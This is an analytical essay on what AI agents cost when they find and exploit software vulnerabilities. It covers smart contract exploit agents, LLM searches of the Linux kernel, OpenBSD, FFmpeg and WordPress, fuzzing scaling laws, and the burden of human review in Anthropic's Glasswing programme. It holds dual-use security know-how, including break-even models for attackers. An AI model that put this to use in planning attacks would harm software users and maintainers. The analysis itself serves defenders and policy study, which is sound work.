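Rare, independent events such as these findings approximately follow a Poisson distribution. With two findings, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing the $3,476 by these limits gives a cost per finding of between $480 and $14,400. At the average revenue of $1,847, the agent could have been making almost $1,400 per exploit or losing more than $12,000. Calling the $1,738 an "upper bound" is therefore too strong, even for the token bill alone.

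If the agent had missed either exploit, the scan would have lost money. With only the first, revenue would have been about $2,500 and the loss about $980; with only the second, revenue would have been about $1,200 and the loss almost $2,300. If scans of this size find two flaws on average, about 41% of them will find one or none, so an attacker who repeatedly scanned similar contracts would often lose money.

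The result also depends on the date of the scan. The first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to buy the coin. A scan that caught it then would have made more than $15,000 in profit with the same token bill.

### What the $109 leaves out

The $218 profit is revenue minus the cost of GPT-5 tokens, with nothing deducted for labour, including the researchers' work to build the system that copies the blockchain, runs the agents and tests the exploits. An attacker could spread the development cost over many scans, as with the DARPA systems, but $218 would pay for just over four hours of work at $50 an hour.

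The $3,476 also leaves out the Sonnet 4.5 run. Xiao and colleagues don't give that run's cost, but they used GPT-5 for the cost analysis because it was cheaper, so Sonnet 4.5 must have cost at least as much. It found nothing that GPT-5 had missed. Together, the two runs cost at least $6,952 and found exploits worth $3,694. An attacker needs only one model but has to choose it before seeing the results.

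A real attacker would also have to pay a blockchain fee for each transaction, and to own or borrow the money to trade with, whereas the simulated agent started with a million BNB. Because the average profit was $109 per exploit, even small charges matter.

Rivals are a larger problem, because only one person can take the money. Four days after the agent discovered the second flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. An anonymous person removed the money from the first contract and returned it to its owners while the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to attacks on cryptocurrency. These events confirm that both flaws were real, but an attacker who scanned a little later would have paid the full $3,476 and earned nothing.

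### A1, tested on contracts with known flaws

A similar agent had much lower costs a few months earlier. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, which reads a contract's code and current state, writes an exploit and runs it on a copy of the blockchain. If the exploit earns nothing, the agent gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. The researchers tested six models on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025, with two runs per model and contract. The 432 runs cost $335.38 in total and produced at least one exploit for 26 of the 36 contracts.

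The next table gives the results by model. The last two columns are calculated, and the final one shows what an exploit would cost if only one contract in a thousand had a flaw and a run on a sound contract cost as much as the average run.

| Model | Average run | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success, one flawed contract in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54.2% | $6.63 | $6,630 |
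| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 25.0% | $2.24 | $2,240 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43.1% | $0.81 | $810 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 16.7% | $0.60 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15.3% | $0.20 | $200 |
| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 18.1% | $0.17 | $170 |

Across all six models, the cost was $2.70 per success and $12.90 per contract exploited at least once. One chart in the paper gives an overall success rate of 16.8%, but the successes listed for each model add up to 124 of 432, or 28.7%. The one-in-a-thousand column is closer to what someone searching new contracts would face, and its values are of the same order of magnitude as the $1,738 from the later study.

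A model that costs more per exploit can still bring in more profit. Each run of o3-pro costs $3.24 more than a run of o3, and o3-pro succeeds on an additional 11% of vulnerable contracts. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, each additional exploit costs about $29,000, so o3-pro is worth using only if the average exploit brings in more than that.

A1's revenue was even more concentrated than its costs. The best exploits for the 26 contracts totalled $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from one contract, Uranium. Five contracts yielded almost nothing, and the median yield was about $6,300.

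The models may also have memorised the Uranium attack. To test this, Gervais and Zhou removed all the functions from eight contracts, and three of the six models still identified Uranium's flaw. Gervais and Zhou say such a result suggests memorisation but does not prove it. If a model has memorised an attack, the cost of running it on the old contract is a poor guide to the cost on a new one.

Only a demonstration version of A1 is public, so *V2E* (2026), which presents a competing system, rebuilt A1 from the original paper. With the same six models and 36 contracts, the rebuilt version reproduced 22 attacks, compared with 26 for the original. If its runs cost the same as the original's, each exploited contract cost $15.24. On two other sets of contracts, the rebuilt A1 gave many more false alarms and missed many more flaws than V2E.

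### Break-even for attackers and defenders

Gervais and Zhou use two models to work out when scanning pays. The first gives the expected profit per contract:

profit = ρ × P × S × R − C

ρ and S mean the same as before. P is the probability that the agent finishes before somebody else attacks, and R is the average revenue, which the researchers cap at $20,000 so that a few huge thefts don't dominate. C is the cost of analysing one contract. To be cautious, they use a high estimate of the token cost, $3 for o3-pro, and add $3 for overhead.

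The estimate of P comes from comparing the agent's running times with how long 19 past flaws had existed before an attacker used them. About half had lasted longer than 24 days. P × S is 46.5% if o3-pro starts as soon as a flaw appears and 21.0% if it starts a week later. If one contract in a thousand is flawed and the revenue is the maximum of $20,000, the expected revenue per contract is $9.30 without a delay and $4.20 after a week. Subtracting the $6 cost leaves a profit of $3.30 without a delay and a loss of $1.80 after a week.

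The paper's text nevertheless states that o3-pro stays profitable at this rate even after 30 days. But a caption in the paper puts the required rate at six flawed contracts in a thousand, which fits the calculation much better.

The second model adds a rival. An attacker and a defender scan the same contracts with the same tool at $3 a scan, and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. The attacker takes the full value V, while the defender reports the flaw for a bounty of 10%. They break even when

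attacker: ρ × V / 2 = c, so V = 2c / ρ

defender: ρ × 0.1 × V / 2 = c, so V = 20c / ρ

If one contract in a thousand is flawed, the attacker breaks even at an average exploit value of $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. Finding one flaw takes a thousand scans, or $3,000. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, but a $10,000 bounty pays for only 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers will have the advantage unless bounties come close to the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs fall tenfold.

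The attacker's break-even point of $6,000 is probably too low. The researchers describe $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's cost per scan, but the average was $3.59, and a 95th percentile is normally above the average. They also assume that a scan finds every flaw. If both sides find the same 54% of flaws and pay $3.59 a scan, the attacker breaks even at about $13,300 and the defender at about $133,000. The ratio is still ten to one because it depends only on the size of the bounty.

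That ratio applies to independent bounty hunters. A contract's owner has the full value at stake and needs to scan only that contract. If the contract has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that an attacker would otherwise exploit, a $3 scan that reliably finds the flaw is worth running once the contract holds more than $3,000. That is half the $6,000 at which an attacker breaks even.

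A competitor would also change the result of the later study. If the GPT-5 agent had an even chance of losing each exploit to a competitor, its exploits would have needed to be worth $3,476 on average to cover its token costs. They were worth $1,847 on average, so the expected loss on the scan would have been about $1,600.

### When a cheap exploit pays

A smart contract usually gives an attacker one sum of money to take, whereas a flaw in ordinary software may affect thousands of people. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the general case with a simple formula:

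value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost to find the vulnerability and develop the exploit)

"Profit per exploit" here means what the attacker gains from one victim. An attack is profitable when it costs less than this gain multiplied by the number of victims. If finding a flaw and writing an exploit costs $1,000 and each victim brings in 50 cents, the attacker needs 2,000 victims to break even. Attackers have preferred popular programs, even though these are usually better protected, because attacking a program with a thousandth of the users costs more than a thousandth as much. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it profitable to attack programs with few users by lowering the cost of finding flaws and writing exploits.

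The researchers tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read their source code for $270, or $1.35 per extension, and reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. Tokens cost about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity flaw.

Reading an extension cost about as much as scanning a smart contract, but finding a confirmed flaw cost less than a hundredth as much as it did for contracts, because almost one extension in ten had a confirmed flaw. The standard of success was also lower. The model could not produce working exploits, so the $90 covers only part of the cost in the formula. It also excludes the time spent on 35 false reports.

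Carlini and colleagues judged that such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable at the time, noting that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for this kind of flaw. However, the formula suggests that a small amount per victim could be enough, since an attacker with 1,000 victims would recover $90 by earning nine cents from each. Whether that is possible depends on the cost of writing and delivering the exploit, which the experiment did not measure.

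The cost term in the formula has to include every failed attempt. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda argues that once an attempt costs about $20, what matters is how many attempts an attacker can afford. The smart contract scan partly supports this. At $1.22 each, almost anyone could afford its 2,849 attempts, but they used up 94% of the revenue.

### Larger revenue in 2026, without the costs

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues published results from an updated version of SCONE-bench. It contained 12 exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, too late to appear in the models' training data. With eight runs per contract, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next model. The post gives no costs for these runs, though it charts spending for a different benchmark, ExploitBench.

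Other recent tests of agents on smart contracts also emphasise revenue. *CyberChainBench* (2026) divides the agent's profit by the profit from the original attack. Its instructions to the agent state that failed attempts carry no penalty and only the best result counts, so an agent that needs fifty attempts can score as well as one that needs two.

*EvoPoC* (2026) lists the number of tokens used for each exploit, so a reader can estimate the cost. For a 2022 attack on a coin called AES, its system used an average of 148,900 tokens and took up to $61,600, almost exactly what the real attacker stole. At the late-2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, those tokens would cost $3.28 even if they were all output tokens. A1 had taken $9,981 from the same contract, so an agent's skill at extracting money can affect the profit far more than its token bill does.

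Such large margins are possible because the agent starts with a contract that somebody has already exploited. Even at $1,000 a run, the 96 runs behind the $35 million would have cost less than $100,000. An attacker's profit would also depend on how many other contracts they would have had to scan before reaching those 12.

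## Searching well-tested software for unknown vulnerabilities, 2025–2026

Most smart contracts contain nothing that an agent can exploit, but operating systems, browsers and media players almost certainly contain vulnerabilities because they have millions of lines of code. Experts and automatic tools have searched that code for decades and removed the vulnerabilities that were easy to find. Since 2025, researchers have also searched it with language models. They report costs of about $4 to almost $20,000 per vulnerability, depending mostly on whether they knew in advance that the vulnerability was there and whether they counted the runs that found nothing.

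### Two hundred runs on the Linux kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, May 2025) describes a search of ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan used OpenAI's o3 without a scaffold or tools. In each run, the model received code and instructions in a single request and replied with a report.

Heelan first tested whether o3 could find a flaw that he had already found by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He gave the model the 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, about 27,000 tokens, and ran it 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs and reported no flaw in 66, and 28 reports were false alarms. (These numbers add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain the difference.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Sonnet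 3.5 never did.

Heelan then supplied the code for all the commands a user can send, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and made another 100 runs. o3 found the known flaw only once. But it also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user out. The software developer Simon Willison notes that this flaw also appeared in only one run. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about one to 50.

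The post gives no cost, but the token counts allow an estimate. At the time, o3 cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each run produced 10,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, the 100 runs with the small input would have cost about $67 and the 100 with the large input about $140. Finding the known flaw would then have cost about $8 per successful run with the small input and $140 with the large one. A few weeks later OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, which would have lowered the $140 to $28.

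Even $140 is a low price for a new flaw in the Linux kernel, but it leaves out Heelan's own work. He had already found several flaws in ksmbd himself. He narrowed the model's search by choosing the code, telling the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and explaining how ksmbd works and what an attacker can do to it. He did not lead the model to the new flaw itself, though that flaw involved the same piece of memory as the known one.

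### One flaw in OpenBSD, four prices

In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic searched on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview. They put each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent could read the code, run the program and test suspected flaws. If it found a vulnerability, it wrote a report with an input that demonstrates it.

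The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Working from the highest-rated files down, the researchers told each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Finally, another agent read the reports and dropped those that were correct but unimportant.

The most serious result of the thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000, was a 27-year-old flaw in the code for network connections, which lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine remotely but not take control of it. With the several dozen lesser findings, the campaign gives at least four prices:

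| Price | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | The run that found the serious flaw | What did the successful run cost, once we know which one it was? |
| Under $20 | $20,000 divided by 1,000 runs | How much should I budget for one more run? |
| About $330 to $560 | $20,000 divided by three to five dozen findings | What did a finding of any severity cost on average? |
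| Under $20,000 | All the runs | What did the whole search that turned up the serious flaw cost? |

The $50 would be a fair price for someone who already knows which file to search, if every run on that file found the flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not report how often such runs succeed. If one in ten did, finding the flaw would cost $500 on average.

One success in a thousand runs also can't be used as the success rate p in the formula c/p, which assumes repeated attempts at the same target. Most of the runs searched files that did not contain this flaw. Repeating the thousand runs on the same files might find it again, but the researchers would gain nothing from that.

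The right budget for such a search is $20,000, but someone who wanted only one serious flaw could have stopped earlier. If the flaw was equally likely to turn up in any of the thousand runs, finding it would take about 500 runs on average and cost $10,000. The ratings should lower this cost further, since the top rating went to files such as those that process data from the internet. But someone who stops at the first serious flaw does not know whether the next file contains a worse one.

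A single success is weak evidence of what the next one would cost. By the method used for the smart contract scan, one finding is consistent with an expected number between 0.025 and 5.6, so the long-run cost of finding a flaw this serious in code like OpenBSD's could be from about $3,600 to $790,000. The average cost per finding, across all severities, is much more reliable because it is based on dozens of findings. That average includes the cost of the runs but not the pay of the contractors who check Anthropic's most severe findings.

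### FFmpeg and two kernel exploits

Searching FFmpeg, the library that most services use to process video, cost about half as much, roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, each run cost $14 to $33, about the same as for OpenBSD.

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the decoder for H.264, a common video format, and several other important flaws. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many, so the cost per finding is unknown. It would be $2,000 with five findings and $500 with twenty. They do not consider the H.264 flaw critical, because an attacker can use it to crash the program but would struggle to do more.

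The researchers also published the cost of two exploits that use known Linux kernel flaws to give an ordinary user root access. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The agent started from the public description of each flaw, so these costs cover exploitation but not the search for the flaws.

These two prices also involve hindsight. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each and succeeded with more than half. The researchers chose to publish the two successes that they thought best showed what the model could do.

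The cost per exploit, including failed attempts, can be estimated roughly. Suppose that a successful attempt cost $1,500, the midpoint of the two upper limits, and that 21 of the 40 succeeded. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, each exploit cost about $2,900. If failures cost 2.4 times as much, as they did when Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max on kernel flaws, each exploit cost about $4,800. But these estimates may be too high, because the researchers wanted to show sophisticated exploits and the typical success may have been simpler and cheaper than these two.

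Both figures are far above the roughly $300 that a GPT-5.5 kernel exploit cost in *ExploitGym*. This is probably partly because Mythos Preview had to get past all the kernel's defences, which the main *ExploitGym* test switched off.

### Searches without a price

Some of Anthropic's most important results have no published cost. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running its file-sharing service. That exploit is worth much more to an attacker than a crash in OpenBSD. The agents scanned hundreds of files, so at $20 a file the search may have cost between $4,000 and $18,000.

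The Linux kernel was harder. After several thousand scans Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a remote exploit. If Anthropic made 3,000 scans at $20 each, it spent $60,000. No success in 3,000 scans is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected three successes, so a remote exploit probably costs at least $20,000. (Mythos Preview did write nearly a dozen exploits that combine several kernel flaws to make a local user root, and the same scans may have paid for some of these.)

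Anthropic's regular test on about a thousand open-source projects gives a broader average, but in runs instead of dollars. The agent makes one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, or one per 12 runs. It gained full control of ten programs, or one per 700 runs. At $20 a run, gaining full control of a program would have cost an average of $14,000, about 60 times as much as a mild crash. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, did not gain full control of any program.

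There is only a guess at what Mozilla spent to find 271 vulnerabilities in this way. Hacktron, a security company, supposes in a post that Mozilla spent at least $100,000 on tokens, or at least $369 per vulnerability. The post's writer had wanted to say $300,000, or about $1,100 each, and calls the number speculation. The same post gives a firmer figure for a search supervised by a professional, which took around $200 in tokens and one to two days of the professional's work. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $400 to $800, two to four times as much as the tokens.

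### Cheaper searches by other companies

After Anthropic published its FFmpeg results, the startup depthfirst searched the same library for a tenth of what Anthropic spent. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* describes depthfirst's agent, which found 21 new vulnerabilities for roughly $1,000, or about $48 each. The Next Web describes the $1,000 as computing costs.

This search is the most similar to Anthropic's of the cheap ones. The agent had no hint about where to look. It studied how FFmpeg takes in outside data, followed that data through about 1.5 million lines of code, and produced an input to demonstrate each flaw it found. Google's Big Sleep, another AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, had recently reported 13 flaws in FFmpeg, and Anthropic had also reported some. Most of the 21 new flaws are memory errors in the code that reads media formats. depthfirst partly developed one of them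 into an exploit that runs an attacker's code, but did not publish a separate cost for that work.

depthfirst's claim to have spent 10% of what Anthropic spent compares two totals. It says nothing about the cost per flaw, because Anthropic's number of findings is unknown. depthfirst also sells its agent to companies that want to find vulnerabilities in their software, so it has a reason to publicise a good result and no obligation to publish searches that found nothing.

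In May 2026, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security presented an even lower figure for WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for a popular system for running websites. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, their agents found more than 300 critical vulnerabilities in 72 hours, at about $20 each. Some of these let an attacker take over a site without logging in.

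The low cost is largely due to the code the agents searched. They did not start with code known to be flawed, but flaws are common in WordPress plugins. There are more than a million of these plugins, and many depend on a single volunteer with no money for security. Researcher Steven Yu warns that $20 will not be enough to find a vulnerability in just any WordPress site, and that the same method may cost more in other software.

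The recorded tokens do not quite account for Yu's figure. The researchers' system recorded about 222 million tokens, or at most 740,000 per vulnerability. Even if all were output tokens, they would cost $16 per vulnerability at the late-2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5. Since most tokens in such work are normally cheaper input tokens, the token bill per vulnerability was probably well under $20, and Yu's figure may include other expenses or runs that the system did not record.

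The cost of finding vulnerabilities with AI can be compared with the bounties paid to human researchers. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) reports that the company, which sells security for WordPress sites, has paid researchers $981,251 for 9,727 vulnerabilities, an average of $101. If the average plugin flaw costs $20 to find, a bounty hunter could keep $81, not counting the value of their own time.

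Exploit Intel reports that its agent took 35 minutes and $8.97 to break into one plugin and extract an administrator's encrypted password. Like the $50 figure for OpenBSD, this covers only a successful run and excludes the cost of searching plugins in which the agent found nothing.

The core of WordPress, which every WordPress site runs, has had much more scrutiny than the plugins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that a researcher named Kues used an AI system to find several flaws in the core and combine them into an exploit that completely takes over a site. The work took a little over ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such an exploit. The magazine compares the $25 with the price of a premium subscription, and if Kues used one, buying the same tokens individually might have cost more.

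A developer who tried to repeat the method on WordPress plugins spent more. He writes at anchor.host that he used up the equivalent of a few weeks of his ChatGPT allowance in a few days. His models did find things, but the difference in spending shows that the cost of one successful search is a poor guide to the cost of another.

The lowest figure for well-tested software is for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on one critical flaw. At first the best model ran for 25 hours and spent $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another did so in 13 minutes for $4.24. (Xint dates the failure to May in one place and to eight months before the last test in another.)

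Xint already knew about the flaw, although the models could not have memorised it because it was not in their training data. An attacker searching V8 does not know whether there is a flaw to find. If that attacker has to search 100 parts of the program at $4.24 each before reaching one with a critical flaw, the search costs $424. The $4.24 is also the cost of the successful model alone, excluding the other six models and any repeated runs.

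The cost of finding this particular flaw fell tenfold in two months, from $43 to $4.24. The drop since the first test is unknown, because that test cost $350 and failed, and a success might have cost any amount more. Xint, which sells AI-powered searches for vulnerabilities, belongs to Theori, one of the finalists in DARPA's competition.

### Why the next finding costs more than the average

Adding machines helps more with finding known flaws again than with finding new ones, at least in fuzzing, the testing with random inputs that DARPA's finalists used. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied nearly 300 open-source programs and two popular fuzzing tools. They found that a fuzzer with twice the machines rediscovers the same flaws in half the time. But finding one more flaw in the same time may require doubling the machines, and finding the next may require doubling them again.

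The researchers simulated additional machines by recording when each flaw appeared in real tests and compressing the times, so that an event after six hours on one machine counted as one after three hours on two. This ignores the work of coordinating many machines, so the real cost would rise faster than the simulation suggests. For vulnerabilities, they used 25 programs with one known flaw each and repeated every test 20 times. A straight line relating the number of additional flaws to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

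An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose the first flaw costs $1,000 and each further flaw requires a doubling of the total:

| Flaws found | Total spent | Average per flaw | Cost of the next flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 | $4,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $3,200 | $16,000 |
| 10 | $512,000 | $51,200 | $512,000 |

A report written after five flaws had been found would accurately give an average cost of $3,200 per flaw, but a reader budgeting for a sixth would need five times that amount, or $16,000.

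A search finds the easy flaws first, because a flaw that one input in a thousand triggers will usually appear within a few thousand inputs, while one that needs a billion tries will not. If about as many flaws need one to two million tries as need two to four million, and so on, each doubling of the effort finds roughly the same number of new flaws.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines, 2.5 million, for another month, finds five critical flaws and repairs them. An attacker with twice as many machines again, five million, would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw in a month. With 250 million machines, the attacker would find at most five.

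Human searchers seem to run out of flaws more slowly than fuzzers do. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery after a time t as proportional to t^−α, so a larger α means that the rate falls faster. It gives an α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers, which change inputs at random without looking at the program, and about 0.4 for all the people who reported flaws to one bounty programme, taken as a group. The law of Böhme and Falk corresponds to an α of 1.

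For OpenBSD, the estimated cost of the next finding depends heavily on the choice of α. Suppose the thousand runs produced 48 findings at an average of $417 each. If α is 0.4, total findings grow as effort to the power of 0.6, so the next finding would cost 1/0.6 times the average, or about $700. If α is 1, and each doubling of effort since the first run produced the same number of findings, the next finding would take about 155 more runs and cost $3,100. If α is 2 or more, the number of findings approaches a ceiling and the next one soon becomes unaffordable.

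### Do agents follow the same pattern?

An agent reads code and forms a theory about it, so it may behave more like the crowd of people than like a fuzzer. Published searches contain some evidence on both sides, but none reports how many different flaws the agent had found after each hundred or thousand runs on the same code, which would answer the question directly.

Agents repeat themselves, so Carlini and colleagues assigned different files to different runs. When Pu and colleagues had a model retry the kernel flaws it had missed, each new crash cost far more than in the first round, although those flaws were already known.

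In Anthropic's test on Firefox, agents wrote exploits for flaws that the browser's developers had already repaired. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary, quotes Anthropic's technical report on the model: "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs." Without those two flaws, the success rate falls from 72.4% to 4.4%, so a success would cost about 16 times as much if every run cost the same. The test measured exploitation, but successes in a search for unknown flaws could be just as concentrated in a few easy ones.

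The main evidence on the other side is that agents find flaws in code where older methods had stopped finding them. According to Anthropic, automatic tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview found it in a campaign that cost about $10,000, while more fuzzing of the same kind would probably have cost a great deal and found nothing there.

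The cost per flaw also seems to fall when a different agent takes over the search. depthfirst writes that recent searches have made it much harder to find vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, yet its agent found 21 that Big Sleep and Mythos Preview had apparently missed, at $48 each. If all agents found the same flaws in the same order, depthfirst should have paid more than its predecessors. The result fits better with a separate cost curve for each combination of model and scaffold, which rises as that system keeps searching. But this is a single case from a company with a product to sell, and the cost of finding another flaw with the same agent is unknown.

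A searcher also has to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing, describes this decision as largely a matter of experience and guesswork, since finding nothing does not prove that nothing is there. A searcher who records duplicates can use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next observation will be something new. The estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

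In Heelan's 100 larger runs, o3 found two real flaws, each in only one run. The estimated chance that another run would find a new flaw was therefore about 2%. At the estimated $1.40 a run, the next new flaw would have cost about $70, the same as the average for the first two. That suggests the search was far from exhausted when Heelan stopped, although an estimate based on two findings could easily be several times too high or too low. The same calculation for OpenBSD would require a second pass over the same files, because each of Anthropic's runs searched a different file, so two runs had little chance of finding the same flaw.

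## Checking the findings, 2026: human verification as the larger cost

Most of the search prices given so far cover only the work up to the agent's report. Someone then has to check whether the flaw is real, whether it is already known and how much harm it could do, and then fix it. In 2026 this work often cost more than the search, and much of it fell to people who had not asked for the search.

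### From a report to a repair

The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), when the agent reports a finding in open-source code, a reviewer repeats the steps in the report to see whether the flaw occurs, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix, and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. If the maintainers agree, they write and release a fix.

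| Step | Question | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Does the flaw occur when someone else tries it? | Anthropic, which hires six security firms, or the maintainers if they get the report unchecked |
| Removing duplicates | Has someone already reported or repaired it? | The same people, and the maintainers again when several finders report one flaw |
| Severity | Who could use the flaw, and what would they gain? | The firms, then the maintainers |
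| Disclosure | What do the maintainers need to know? | The finder writes the report, and the maintainers read and answer it |
| Repair | How can the flaw be removed without breaking the program? | The maintainers, then every user who installs the update |

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for running the model, while many of the people who fix the flaws are volunteers.

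### Which matters more, accuracy or review time?

Suppose $1,000 of tokens produces 100 reports, each report costs $50 to review, and 20 of the reports describe real flaws. The tokens alone cost $50 per real flaw. Review adds $5,000, which raises the cost per real flaw to $6,000 / 20 = $300.

If t is the token cost per report, v the review cost per report and q the share of reports that are real, the full-cost formula, leaving out computing and engineering, becomes

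(t + v) / q

With t at $10, the cost per real finding is:

| Review cost per report | 10% real | 20% real | 50% real | 90% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $200 | $100 | $40 | $22 |
| $50 | $600 | $300 | $120 | $67 |
| $200 | $2,100 | $1,050 | $420 | $233 |

Improving accuracy lowers the cost more than an equal proportional improvement in review time or token price. Doubling the share of real reports to 40% halves the cost to $150. Halving the review time lowers it to $175, because the tokens still cost the same, and halving the price of tokens saves $25.

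Eliminating human review would save slightly more than eliminating false reports, though. If every report were real, each finding would still cost $60 because someone would have to read the report. If a program checked the reports for free, each finding would cost $50, even with four out of five reports false.

The example also assumes that a false report takes as long to review as a real one. Obvious false reports cost less to review than plausible ones. If a reviewer could dismiss each false report for $10, the cost per real finding would drop from $300 to $140.

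### Thousands of findings, hundreds of repairs

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that outside contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. By then, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found.

The 89% measures agreement on severity in a selected sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its reviewers first. If the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, that may also have raised the agreement.

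A larger sample gave a less favourable result. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so Anthropic needed about 1.6 reviews for each serious vulnerability it confirmed.

The next table compares the counts for that date, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), with newer counts from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The newer counts include findings from other Claude models.

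| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the models produced about 91. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". At the firms' pace, the 31,590 findings still waiting in November would take more than three years to review, even if the models found nothing new. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that the backlog would take 2.4 years to reach maintainers.

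Anthropic hasn't published what it pays the firms. At $159 an hour, the client's price for a penetration tester in the study by Happe and colleagues, one hour per review would cost about $1 million, or $169 per valid finding. A full day per review would cost $8.1 million, or about $1,350 per valid finding. A finding in OpenBSD cost roughly $330 to $560 in tokens, so for software like that, review costs more than the tokens only when it takes more than two to three hours.

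Maintainers often review the findings themselves. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. These reports cost Anthropic less, but maintainers have to identify the false ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

The share judged valid, 94.2% in November, is also higher than the share that leads to a repair. It includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October, partly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

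*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the programme almost five months after it began. Garrity wrote it for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic then had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 appeared in its public ledger. The ledger listed 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed, 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

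He doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry. His comparison of severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

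Delay also wastes some money. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the money spent finding and checking those flaws did not lead to any repairs.

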